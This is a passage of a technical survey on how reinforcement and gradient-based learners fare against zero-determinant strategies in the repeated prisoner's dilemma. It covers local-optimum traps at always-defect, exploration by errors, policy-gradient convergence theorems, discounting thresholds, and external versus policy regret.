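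Hao and colleagues also simulated four games, with payoffs (2, −1, 3, 0), between a fixed controller and a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from the rewards its moves bring. They report that the controllers led play to the intended outcomes. In one game, the controller stayed ahead for a long time before both players settled into mutual cooperation. This evidence is useful because only one of the four controllers, (1, 0.2, 0.8, 0), was an exact ZD strategy. But four games are too few to show how often learners with other starting points would get stuck. The learner also estimated the value of each move after each outcome, instead of making small changes to its strategy that raise its payoff.

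The two cooperation-enforcing controllers in those games were forgiving as well. After exploiting the learner, they cooperated with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. A learner that always defected would have gained 2 points from a first cooperative move against one of them and 1 point against the other, so neither controller set the trap that the grudge-holder sets. A controller that wants to use inequalities can check this in advance. If it never cooperates after mutual defection, a first cooperative move gains the learner

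$$\frac{p_{DC}(T-P)}{1-p_{CD}}-(P-S),$$

and the controller should make sure that this is positive. Passing the check removes the trap at always-defect but does not rule out others.

Mirani and McAvoy reply to Hao and colleagues that controlling the region of possible payoffs is not enough to control a selfish learner's path. They suspect that only a quite limited class of games and strategies guarantees success, though they could not identify a pattern. One difficulty, discussed in the next section, is that a learner gets little information about situations it no longer visits.

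Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) still repeat Hao and colleagues' broader conclusion about self-optimising opponents in the introduction to *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, and they do not cite Mirani and McAvoy. They study players who internally value either cooperation or defection and who lose payoff whenever their behaviour departs from that value. They prove that ZD strategies do not exist under these losses, and they construct strategies that enforce inequalities instead.

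Liu and colleagues do not test that conclusion. To check an inequality, they draw 10,000 random strategies for the opponent and plot the resulting payoffs, which fall on the intended side of the line. None of these opponents learns, and they list opponents that follow a learning rule, such as reinforcement learning, among the subjects for future work.

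## Why the learner gets stuck: situations it no longer visits

With payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3), a learner that always defects against a fair controller earns 3 per round when it could earn 4, yet no small change to its strategy raises its payoff. This is because changing its reply to an outcome affects its long-run payoff only if that outcome keeps occurring. A learner that always defects never reaches mutual cooperation, so it can't learn from its payoff how to reply to it.

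### The learner's problem as a decision process

To the learner, a controller with a fixed memory-one strategy is part of the environment. The learner therefore faces a Markov decision process, in which it repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The states are the four possible outcomes of the last round, written with the controller's move first, and the actions are cooperation and defection. If the controller cooperates with probability p after the current outcome, a learner that cooperates moves to CC with probability p and to DC otherwise. A learner that defects moves to CD with probability p and to DD otherwise.

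A learner that knows the controller's four probabilities can compute its best strategy exactly. Mirani and McAvoy point out that if three of the learner's probabilities stay fixed, its payoff always rises, always falls or stays the same as the fourth increases. The learner can therefore move each probability in turn to 0 or 1 without lowering its payoff, so one of the sixteen strategies made up only of zeros and ones must be optimal. The learner can find it by comparing their payoffs, taking the opening moves into account where they matter.

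In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2019) treat the harder problem of finding one strategy to use against several fixed opponents. They write the payoff against each opponent as a ratio of two quadratic functions of the player's four probabilities, which is not concave, so a climber may find more than one peak. Their exact method lists every strategy that could be a peak and compares the payoffs, but the list is too hard to compute for large problems, so they use a numerical search for those. They also show that a best response need not be unique. Against an unconditional cooperator, (1/2, 0, 0, 0) does as well as always-defect, because the learner never returns to mutual cooperation after its first defection.

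A learner that isn't given the controller's probabilities can estimate them only for outcomes that occur in play. If it always defects, it gets no data on how the controller responds to mutual cooperation.

A learner that climbs by small steps has the same difficulty. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general formula for the gradient when a learner adjusts its action probabilities directly: each component is the frequency of a state multiplied by the value of an action there. With two actions, this becomes

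slope for a reply = share of rounds with that outcome × gain from cooperating once after it.

Chen and Zinger found the same two factors in their proof. If the share is zero, the slope is zero, however large the gain would be.

### Why climbing ends on the boundary

The formula also helps explain Mirani and McAvoy's theorem that the learner always ends with at least one probability at 0 or 1, unless the controller is an equalizer or plays "repeat". Their proof uses linear algebra to find the payoffs (R, S, T, P) that make all four slopes zero for a given pair of strategies. When the learner's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, these are exactly the payoffs for which the controller is an equalizer.

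There is a shorter argument that uses two facts about decision processes. One is that the set of states that keep recurring is the same for every fully mixed strategy, meaning one that never rules out an action. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, build their analysis on this. The other is the performance difference lemma, which compares an old strategy **q** with a new strategy **q′**:

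$$\pi_Y(\mathbf q')-\pi_Y(\mathbf q)=\sum_s v'_s\,(q'_s-q_s)\,g_s.$$

Here $q_s$ is the learner's probability of cooperating after outcome $s$, $v'_s$ is the share of rounds with that outcome under the new strategy, and $g_s$ is the gain from cooperating once after that outcome under the old strategy.

If all four slopes are zero for a fully mixed learner, the gain must be zero after every outcome that recurs. Any other fully mixed strategy leads to the same recurring outcomes, so every term in the sum is zero and the new strategy earns the same payoff. The landscape is therefore flat, and the controller is an equalizer.

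So climbing leads the learner to the boundary, the only place where its own choices can remove an outcome from play. Lee and Ryu show that the boundary is also the only place where the payoff can jump.

### The trap worked out

Mirani and McAvoy's controller (1, 0.85, 0.15, 0) is a convenient example because it is a fair ZD strategy under both the payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3) and the conventional payoffs. The formulas for a fair strategy use only the payoff difference T − S, which is 5 in both games.

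If the learner always defects, play soon settles into mutual defection and stays there. If the learner then cooperates for one round, the controller's probability of cooperating in the next round is 0.15 higher than if the learner had defected. Once the controller cooperates, it keeps cooperating for 1/0.15 rounds on average, even if the learner has gone back to always defecting. One cooperative move therefore gives the learner, on average, 0.15 × 1/0.15 = 1 extra round of exploiting a cooperator, which is worth T − P more than a round of mutual defection.

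With payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3), that extra round is worth 2 points. When the learner cooperates, it gives up 1 point if the controller also cooperates in that round, since it gets 4 instead of 5, and 3 points if the controller defects. The learner has a net gain of 1 point in the first case and a net loss of 1 in the second. With the conventional payoffs, the extra round is worth 4 points and the losses are 2 and 1, so the learner gains either way.

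The next table gives the expected gain from cooperating once after each outcome.

| Last outcome | Learner's probability | Controller cooperates next with probability | Share of rounds | Gain with (4, 0, 5, 3) | Gain with (3, 0, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | $q_{CC}$ | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| **CD** | $q_{DC}$ | 0.85 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| **DC** | $q_{CD}$ | 0.15 | 0 | −0.70 | 2.85 |
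| **DD** | $q_{DD}$ | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

In the first game, cooperating would help the learner after mutual cooperation and after it has exploited the controller, but only mutual defection recurs, and cooperating after that loses the learner 1 point. The slope of the learner's payoff is therefore −1 for $q_{DD}$ and zero for the other three cooperation probabilities. Since $q_{DD}$ is already 0, the learner cannot lower it, so its strategy stops changing.

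Press and Dyson's gradient at always-defect also consists of three zeros followed by the gain from a first cooperative move, using the formula in the previous section. For a fair controller this gain is S + T − 2P, which is −1 in the first game and 3 in the second. Press and Dyson noticed that the expression becomes negative when P is close enough to R, but then studied the conventional payoffs, for which it is positive.

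With those payoffs, cooperating after the outcome that always recurs benefits the learner, so it can escape constant defection. Suppose it raises $q_{DD}$ to 0.1 and otherwise still defects. DC and CD now each occur in one round out of twelve, so the learner starts to get information about its replies to them. As it learns to cooperate after those outcomes too, the two players begin to reach mutual cooperation, and the last of the four slopes becomes positive.

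Whether a learner is trapped also depends on replies it never uses, which helps explain why the same controller traps some learners and not others. In the (4, 0, 5, 3) game, a learner playing (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) also ends in permanent mutual defection and earns 3. If it cooperated once after mutual defection, play would usually return straight to mutual defection. But about 12% of the time, the players would reach mutual cooperation first, and a long spell of higher payoffs would typically follow. Cooperating once would therefore gain the learner 0.30 points on average, so the slope for $q_{DD}$ is positive and the learner leaves mutual defection.

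With the conventional payoffs, a learner can get stuck in a similar way against the grudge-holder (1, 0, 0.05, 0.05). If the learner always defects, only CD and DD recur, and it would lose 1 point by cooperating once after CD and 0.86 after DD. It would gain 1.81 points by cooperating after mutual cooperation, but mutual cooperation never occurs while it always defects.

### How exact computation escapes

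Policy iteration, a classical method for solving decision processes, escapes the (4, 0, 5, 3) trap in two steps. It computes the value of each action in every state, including states that never occur, and then switches to the better action in each state.

The learner starts from always-defect and bases its first step on the gains in the table. It switches to cooperation after CC and CD but keeps defecting after DC and DD, which makes it a tit-for-tat player. Once play has settled into mutual defection, its payoff is still 3. But if it cooperated once after mutual defection, it would have a 13% chance of reaching mutual cooperation and staying there, which would raise its expected long-run payoff to 3.13. In the second step, the learner therefore switches to cooperation after DD. The same calculation favours cooperation after DC, so the learner now always cooperates and earns 4.

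Gradient ascent cannot take the first of these steps because it multiplies each gain by the share of rounds in which the corresponding outcome occurs. At always-defect, that share is zero for both useful gains.

### Wider search and accidental errors

Mirani and McAvoy tested two changes that might help a learner escape. The first replaced gradient ascent with a random search. At each step the learner draws a new value for each of its probabilities within ε of the current one, and switches to the new strategy if it has a higher payoff. A run ends after 10,000 steps without a switch.

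They took 100 memory-one controllers for which gradient ascent had several end points and ran 1,000 learners against each one at ten values of the search width ε, from 0.01 to 0.5. This gave nine increases in ε per controller, or 900 in total. About 49% of these increases raised the learners' average final payoff, about 16% lowered it, and the rest made no difference. Most controllers had at least one increase that lowered the average: 55% had one or two, and another 22% had three or more.

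Wider search generally helped, but not reliably. In the trap described above, even the widest search (ε = 0.5) would fail if each strategy were judged by its exact long-run payoff. Starting from always-defect, the learner cannot try any probability of cooperating above 0.5, and no strategy within that limit earns more than 3 against that controller. A wide search can also make the outcome worse, probably because the learner accepts any improvement and may jump from the slope of a high peak to the slope of a lower one.

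The second change was more successful. The learner still climbs the gradient, but with a small probability ε it now plays the opposite of the move it intended, which game theorists call a trembling hand. A learner that always intends to defect therefore cooperates in a fraction ε of rounds, and all four outcomes can recur. The learner accounts for these errors when it computes its payoff. The controller makes no errors.

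Mirani and McAvoy ran 500 such learners against each of 1,000 memory-one controllers in three games: (2, −1, 7, 0), (3, 0, 5, 1) and (4, 0, 5, 3). All 1.5 million runs reached the highest available payoff, to two decimal places. Some first spent a long time near an end point where an error-free learner would have stopped.

Errors help because they return the learner to situations where cooperating more would raise its payoff. In the trap, once CC and CD recur, even rarely, the slopes for $q_{CC}$ and $q_{DC}$ are positive, so always-defect is no longer a local optimum.

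### What the convergence theorems require

Mirani and McAvoy left open whether anyone could prove that a learner with errors always reaches the best long-run payoff against any memory-one controller. Research on policy gradient methods, which improve a strategy by following the slope of its expected payoff, contains several theorems that seem relevant. Most of them rest on an inequality of this kind:

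$$\text{shortfall from the best payoff}\ \le\ \max_s\frac{v^*_s}{v_s}\times G.$$

Here $v^*_s$ and $v_s$ are the shares of time that the best strategy and the current strategy spend in state s, and G is the largest improvement the current slopes predict for any permitted change of strategy. When climbing stops, G is zero. If the current strategy visits every state that the best one visits, the ratio is finite, so the shortfall is also zero.

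The inequality gives no guarantee when the learner is trapped in always-defect. The best strategy spends all its time in mutual cooperation (CC) and always-defect spends none there, so the ratio of the two times is infinite. G is zero, but the learner's payoff is a full point below the best payoff.

Agarwal and colleagues prove the inequality for discounted problems and use it to show that projected gradient ascent gets as close as desired to the best payoff. They keep the ratio finite by assuming that the process sometimes starts in each state that matters. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) makes a similar assumption and proves that, in a finite decision process where the learner may use any strategy, every point where gradient ascent can stop is optimal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the assumption would mean that some games start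 as if the players had just cooperated. A learner training in a simulator could arrange that, but one that keeps playing the same controller cannot.

Theorems for long-run average payoffs don't need these restarts, but they restrict the decision process itself. *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues, 2024) proves that projected gradient ascent reaches the best average payoff, with a shortfall after k steps that shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. The theorem requires that the learner can reach every state from every other state, whatever strategy it uses. No memory-one controller can satisfy this if the states are the four outcomes, because each state records the learner's own last move. A learner that always defects can therefore never reach CC or DC.

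*Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) relaxes the requirement. Its guarantee allows states that the process leaves for good, as long as every strategy has a single set of recurring states. The repeated game does not meet this weaker requirement either, whatever the controller does. If the learner plays "repeat", it cooperates forever after an opening cooperation and defects forever after an opening defection, so the process has two separate sets of recurring states.

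Lee and Ryu allow several such sets. Their learner must take each action with probability at least α, and they prove that it converges to the best payoff possible under that restriction. The theorem covers every memory-one controller and all payoffs, including those with S + T below 2P.

However, the learner in their theorem adjusts each reply according to the value of the actions in that state. Unlike the ordinary gradient, its update is not multiplied by how often the state occurs. Near always-defect in the (4, 0, 5, 3) game, the learner would raise $q_{CC}$ at full speed even if mutual cooperation hardly ever happened. This requires the value of cooperating in states that it rarely visits. When the learner has to estimate these values, Lee and Ryu assume a simulator that can start from any state and action.

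The minimum probability also involves a trade-off. In one of Lee and Ryu's test problems, where the best payoff is 1, a minimum of 0.01 lowers the attainable payoff to about 0.98. The constant in their bound on the shortfall, the largest ratio of visit frequencies, is about 66 in that problem. Making the minimum ten times smaller cuts the lost payoff to a tenth but increases the constant about tenfold.

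### Whether the open question is settled

None of these theorems answers Mirani and McAvoy's question as it stands. Some require restarts, others exclude the repeated game, and Lee and Ryu's covers a different learning rule. But the performance difference lemma leads to an answer in a few steps.

1. With an error rate ε below one-half, the learner's actual probabilities of cooperating always lie between ε and 1 − ε. All these strategies are fully mixed, so the same outcomes recur under each of them.

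2. Suppose gradient ascent stops at one of these strategies. After every recurring outcome, either the gain from cooperating once is zero, or the learner's probability is already at the limit that the gain favours.

3. Any other permitted strategy can therefore change these probabilities only in directions that do not help. Every term in the performance difference lemma is then zero or negative, so no permitted strategy pays more.

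Against any memory-one controller except "repeat", every stopping point is therefore the best the learner can do with its error rate. The argument excludes "repeat" because the payoff against it depends on how play began. Since the payoff varies smoothly over the permitted strategies, projected gradient ascent with small enough steps approaches such stopping points, a standard result that Bhandari and Russo set out. So for long-run outcomes and exact gradients, the answer is yes, as the simulations suggested.

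The result does not apply to a learner without errors, which can still fall into the traps described in the previous section. It also compares the learner only with other strategies that have the same error rate. This makes little difference against the fair controller in the (4, 0, 5, 3) game, because a learner that cooperates 99% of the time earns 3.97 instead of 4. But the controller (1, 0, 0, 0) never cooperates again after any defection, including one made in error. With the conventional payoffs, a learner with errors earns less than 1 against it in the long run, however rare the errors are, while an error-free cooperator earns 3.

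The argument also gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes, because the ratio of visit frequencies in the inequality can be very large, even though it is finite once the learner makes errors.

### Local optima and slow plateaus

Without errors, always-defect in the (4, 0, 5, 3) game is a local optimum. Nearby strategies with $q_{DD}=0$ earn the same 3 points, and those with $q_{DD}$ above 0 earn less, so more time would not help the learner. With errors, the same region becomes a plateau, where the payoff rises in some direction but so gradually that the learner hardly moves.

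Mirani and McAvoy give an example with the conventional payoffs and the controller (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), the first of the two severe cases in the previous section. A learner with an error rate of 0.001 moves close to always-defect, stays there for a long time, and eventually moves away and earns a much better payoff.

The share-and-gain formula explains the delay. Near always-defect, this controller cooperates in about 1.5% of rounds and the learner cooperates by mistake in 0.1%, so mutual cooperation occurs in only about 15 rounds per million. Cooperating once after mutual cooperation would gain the learner about 1.92 points, but multiplying that gain by such a small share gives a slope for $q_{CC}$ of only 0.000029. With Mirani and McAvoy's step size of 0.01, raising $q_{CC}$ by 0.1 would take about 350,000 steps at that initial rate. Learning speeds up later, because a learner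 that sometimes continues mutual cooperation also experiences it more often.

Plateaus can be far worse in larger problems. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states in which only the last state brings a reward and several actions lead away from it. If the learner chooses the correct action with a probability below one-quarter in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For H = 100, this limit is about one trillionth, even though the learner's total payoff is more than 12 points below the best possible. Most of the higher-order derivatives that a more sophisticated learner might use are just as small.

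A learner that visits every state can still get stuck in a local optimum if it cannot choose its reply to each state separately. In an example by Bhandari and Russo, an agent receives a penalty of 1 per round for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right and 2 for moving between them. It must choose "right" with the same probability on both sides. If it starts by nearly always choosing "left", a slightly higher probability of "right" mainly adds moves back and forth, which carry the largest penalty, so the agent settles permanently on the left. This obstacle disappears if the agent has a separate probability for each side and can start on either side. A learner that can adjust only its overall rate of cooperation has the same limitation.

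In a simulation, a plateau can look like a local optimum. Mirani and McAvoy's stopping rule ends a run once the slope falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁷, even if the learner would eventually have escaped. The trap in the (4, 0, 5, 3) game is not such a plateau, because the slopes there are exactly zero or point out of the permitted range.

A learner that has to estimate slopes from play has even more trouble telling the two apart. In the example with errors, 10,000 rounds near always-defect would usually contain no mutual cooperation, so the learner would have no evidence of a better reply.

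## What the learner counts as success: horizon, memory and regret

A learner can search perfectly and still end far from mutual cooperation if it maximises something other than its long-run average payoff. Under Premise 4, the learner climbs that average. Many learning programs instead give later payoffs less weight, or compare each move with what another move would have earned in the same round. Most of the examples below use the conventional payoffs and a controller that plays the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2). Chen and Zinger's theorem covers this game and controller, so any failure comes from the learner's objective.

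### A learner that discounts the future

Reinforcement learners usually have a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A point that the learner will earn k rounds from now counts as only $\delta^k$ points today. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, set out the equations that such a learner's best strategy must satisfy against a fixed memory-one opponent. Let V(s) be the highest discounted total that the learner can expect after outcome s, written with the controller's move first, and let $p_s$ be the controller's probability of cooperating next. The learner's two options are then worth

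$$\begin{aligned}\text{cooperate:}&\quad p_s[3+\delta V(CC)]+(1-p_s)[0+\delta V(DC)]\\ \text{defect:}&\quad p_s[5+\delta V(CD)]+(1-p_s)[1+\delta V(DD)]\end{aligned}$$

and V(s) is the larger of the two. The strategy "always cooperate" solves these equations if the learner never gains by defecting once and then returning to cooperation. We can check this in four steps.

1. Find what a cooperative move by the controller is worth to a learner that always cooperates. Call this value K. The learner gets 3 instead of 0 in that round. In the next round, the controller cooperates with probability 1 instead of 0.8, so a fifth of the advantage carries over. Hence K = 3 + 0.2δK, which gives K = 3/(1 − 0.2δ).

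2. Suppose the players have just cooperated, so the controller will certainly cooperate now. By defecting, the learner gains 2 points at once. But the controller's probability of cooperating in the next round falls from 1 to 0.3, which costs the learner 0.7δK.

3. Cooperating is at least as good if 0.7δ × 3/(1 − 0.2δ) ≥ 2. This simplifies to 2.1δ ≥ 2 − 0.4δ, so δ must be at least 0.8.

4. If the controller defects in the current round, cooperating costs the learner 1 point and raises the controller's next probability from 0.2 to 0.8. This pays if 0.6δK ≥ 1, which requires only δ ≥ 0.5. After outcomes other than mutual cooperation, the learner faces a mixture of these two cases, so 0.8 is enough everywhere.

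Below 0.8, the learner's best strategy changes in stages. The payoffs in the next table are ordinary long-run averages, without discounting.

| Learner's discount factor | When the learner cooperates | Learner's average | Controller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.80 | always | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.71 to 0.80 | except after mutual cooperation | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| 0.50 to 0.71 | only after its own defections | 2.64 | 2.29 |
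| 0.46 to 0.50 | only after mutual defection | 2.38 | 1.75 |
| below 0.46 | never | 1.89 | 0.78 |

Each strategy in the table is the global optimum for a learner with that discount factor, so a wider search or more exploration would not change the result.

Even above the threshold, the incentive to cooperate can be small. At δ = 0.9, a learner that always cooperates with this controller expects a discounted total of 30 points after mutual cooperation, and a single defection would lower that total by only 0.3. Usui and Ueda give a similar case, with payoffs (4, 0, 6, 1) and an opponent that plays win-stay, lose-shift. At δ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 40 and defecting 39.3.

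The threshold depends on φ, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. By the same steps, it is 1/(1 + 2.5φ) for any fair or generous ZD strategy with the conventional payoffs, and it does not depend directly on the slope χ. Reducing φ from the example's 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the line unchanged but raises the threshold to 0.98. Tit-for-tat has φ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.67. Steeper lines limit φ to smaller values, so with a slope of 5 the threshold is at least 0.87. A controller that expects an impatient learner should therefore react strongly and keep the slope close to 1.

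### A controller that plans for discounting

The threshold of 0.8 applies when the learner discounts future payoffs but the controller's strategy is designed for long-run averages. Miyagawa and colleagues' theorem applies when the controller builds the discount factor into its own strategy, and with these payoffs it requires only a discount factor above 1/2. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) also treats the discount factor as part of the ZD strategy. A controller designed this way enforces a linear relationship between the two players' discounted payoffs, so the learner's discounted payoff is highest at mutual cooperation.

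For example, a controller designed for δ = 0.75 can open with cooperation and then play roughly (1, 0.04, 0.84, 0.09), which enforces a generous line with slope 3 between the discounted payoffs. The learner's best reply is to always cooperate. Against (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), the same learner would defect after every round of mutual cooperation. The first strategy discourages this by almost never cooperating right after the learner exploits it.

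The controller doesn't need to know δ exactly, because always cooperating is the best reply to the new strategy for any learner with δ of at least about 0.63. But the new strategy is not a ZD strategy for undiscounted averages, so the controller loses Chen and Zinger's guarantee for a learner that adjusts its play to raise its long-run average payoff.

The controller itself must also not start learning. Usui and Ueda studied two players who take turns learning a best reply to each other. They found that if both settle on the same deterministic memory-one strategy, it cannot be always-cooperate, because each player would then gain by defecting. With the conventional payoffs, it can only be always-defect or, for δ above 1/2, the strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), which never cooperates again after any defection.

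### One cooperation probability instead of four

A learner without memory cooperates with the same probability c whatever happened in the last round. It can still cooperate fully, by setting c = 1. Against the generous controller, its long-run payoff rises steadily from 1.89 at c = 0 to 2.56 at c = 0.5 and 3 at c = 1. Under the conditions of Chen and Zinger's theorem, the payoff never falls as c rises, because raising c raises all four of the learner's cooperation probabilities together, and raising any of them never lowers the payoff.

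Whether the learner discovers this depends on how it evaluates c. If it holds c constant for many rounds, records the average payoff and then tries another value, it finds that cooperating more raises its payoff. If it credits each move with the payoff from the same round, it finds that cooperating lowers its payoff. For example, if the learner cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round, the controller cooperates in 59% of rounds, independently of the learner's move in that round. The learner averages 1.76 in rounds where it cooperates and 3.35 in rounds where it defects, so it learns to defect.

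Patience does not help such a learner. With no memory there is only one state, and the equations above become

$$Q(C)=3a+\delta V,\qquad Q(D)=5a+(1-a)+\delta V,$$

where a is the share of rounds in which the controller cooperates. The term for the future is the same for both moves and cancels. Defection therefore comes out ahead by 1 + a, whether δ is 0 or 0.999.

A learner that remembers the last round can value each of that round's four possible outcomes separately. It can observe that the controller always cooperates after mutual cooperation but only 30% of the time after the learner exploits it. The future terms for cooperating and defecting now differ, so a learner with δ above 0.8 has the information it needs to prefer cooperation.

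Memory also lets a learner use strategies that a single probability of cooperating cannot represent, such as alternating between cooperation and defection. In the (2, −1, 7, 0) game described earlier, alternating earns an average of 3 per round against tit-for-tat, while a learner with only one probability earns at most 2.25.

Remembering more than one round would not help the learner against a memory-one controller. Press and Dyson showed this for long-run average payoffs, and Ueda (2022), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proves a counterpart for learners that discount the future: if the opponent reacts only to the last round, the best reply also depends only on the last round. Extra memory does enlarge the search, from 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round to 65,536 with a memory of two.

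### External regret

Much of the theory of online learning judges a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what some alternative would have earned. The standard version is external regret. If the learner plays $a_t$ and the controller plays $b_t$ in round t, and u gives the learner's payoff, external regret after n rounds is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{n}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}u(a_t,b_t).$$

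The first sum is what the learner's total would have been if it had played one fixed action throughout and the controller had made the same moves. With a no-regret algorithm, the difference grows more slowly than n, so regret per round approaches zero.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best fixed action by this measure is always defection. Against the same opposing moves, every cooperative move costs the learner 2 points if the controller cooperated and 1 point if it defected. External regret per round is therefore exactly

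$$2v_{CC}+v_{DC},$$

where the v's are the shares of rounds with those outcomes. It can approach zero only if the learner almost stops cooperating. The controller cannot prevent this by choosing a different strategy, because the two costs come from the one-round payoffs.

A common no-regret algorithm gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total it would have earned so far, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. Defection would have earned at least 1 point more than cooperation in every round. If each point multiplies the weight by $e^{0.1}$, the odds of cooperation after 50 rounds are at most about 1 to 148.

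Once the learner has almost stopped cooperating, the generous controller cooperates in two rounds out of nine. The learner then earns 1.89 per round and the controller 0.78, although the learner could earn 3 by always cooperating. But if the learner uses its data to calculate what always cooperating would have earned against the controller's actual moves, it gets only 0.67 per round, because the calculation leaves out the extra cooperation that the controller would have offered in response.

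De Farias and Megiddo start from this problem in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. They study programs that choose among "experts", which are strategies that recommend a move each round. They point out that a regret-minimising program learns to defect against tit-for-tat because it cannot connect the opponent's cooperation with its own.

### Policy regret

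In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) trace the fault to how external regret compares moves. It evaluates the alternatives as if the opponent would still react to the moves the learner actually made, which could never happen. The paper also notes that a learner can reduce its regret by making the alternatives look bad, without learning to choose well.

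Their replacement, policy regret, lets the opponent respond to the alternative. If $b_t(a,\dots,a)$ is the move that the controller would have made in round t had the learner played a from the start, policy regret is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{n}u\big(a,\,b_t(a,\dots,a)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}u(a_t,b_t),$$

with expected values where moves are random. Against the generous controller, the two measures rank the learner's options in opposite orders.

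| Learner | Actual payoff per round | Always-defect against the same moves | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 2.56 | 3.35 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Always defects | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 | 1.11 |

A learner can't observe how the controller would have responded to a different history, but it can find out by repeating the same action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari convert ordinary no-regret algorithms by having the learner play each chosen action for a whole block of rounds and give the algorithm only the block's average payoff. The next table shows what the learner would see against the generous controller if it started each block at the least favourable moment for cooperation.

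| Rounds in the block | Average from cooperating after a long spell of defection | Average from defecting after a long spell of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 3.04 |
| 6 | 2.51 | 2.46 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 2.06 |

Even under these conditions, cooperation scores higher when blocks last six rounds or more. In shorter blocks, the average depends mostly on the controller's reaction to the previous block.

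Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that the method works against opponents whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret then grows at most about as fast as $n^{2/3}$, so reducing the bound on regret per round to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. Tit-for-tat meets the condition with m = 1. The generous controller does not quite meet it, because its next move also depends on its own last move, which depends on earlier play. But the influence of earlier play shrinks by a factor of at least five each round, so long blocks still give a nearly correct comparison.

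### Following one strategy for longer and longer

De Farias and Megiddo's own solution also uses repetition. Their program sometimes tries an expert at random, with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise follows the expert with the best average payoff so far. When it picks an expert for the kth time, it follows that expert for k rounds. It records only the payoffs earned while that expert was in control.

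The program provably does at least as well in the long run as the best expert would have done alone, provided that the opponent is "flexible". An opponent is flexible if the average payoff from following an expert settles quickly enough at a value that does not depend on earlier play. Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect", so the program learns to cooperate with it. The generous controller is flexible too, since always cooperating eventually earns 3 per round and always defecting 1.89, whatever happened before.

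This kind of learner also avoids some traps that stop one that improves in small steps. When it follows "always cooperate" for hundreds of rounds, it outlasts the grudge-holder's retaliation, which lasts about twenty rounds on average, and learns that steady cooperation earns a higher payoff. It escapes the fair controller's trap in the (4, 0, 5, 3) game in the same way.

No learning method can guarantee success against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that bases all later losses on the learner's first move, so the learner cannot recover from a wrong one. The unforgiving controller (1, 0, 0, 0) has a similar effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After defecting once, the learner can never find out by testing that steady cooperation would have earned 3.

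*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* points out that the original theorem also doesn't specify how long learning takes. It extends the approach to an infinite list of experts that includes every possible computer program.

### Later work on adaptive opponents

Against some opponents, a learner cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this with an opponent that responds to the learner's last two actions. If those actions were the same, the learner gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. The learner does best by repeating one action forever, but its external regret then grows by 1/2 every round.

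The generous controller creates the same conflict in a much more familiar game. To have low external regret, the learner must stop cooperating, and its policy regret is then 1.11 per round.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that if both players use no-regret algorithms that barely react to recent moves, low external regret implies low policy regret. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such algorithms end up defecting against each other. Neither has much policy regret, because the other would hardly have responded to cooperation. The result does not cover a ZD controller, because it enforces its line by reacting strongly to the last round.

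The conflict disappears if the learner compares whole strategies instead of single moves. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024), the learner chooses a strategy for each episode of play, and the opponent may choose its own strategy in response. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that if the opponent's strategy never changes, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process and policy regret becomes ordinary regret. As the previous section explained, a fixed controller fits this case because its moves respond to the learner but its four probabilities do not. The learner can therefore correctly treat those probabilities as fixed when it considers an alternative strategy.

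Opponents that adapt their strategies are harder to learn against. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that learning can remain impractical even if the opponent has a short memory and a constant rule for responding, because the learner may have to try an enormous number of strategies. Their efficient algorithms need opponents that respond similarly to similar strategies. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) constructs partners that defeat learners which never commit to one expert for good, including de Farias and Megiddo's program. The partner predicts when the learner will next switch, and makes the learner wait beyond that point to learn anything about the expert's long-term payoff. A fixed memory-one controller does not delay the learner in this way.

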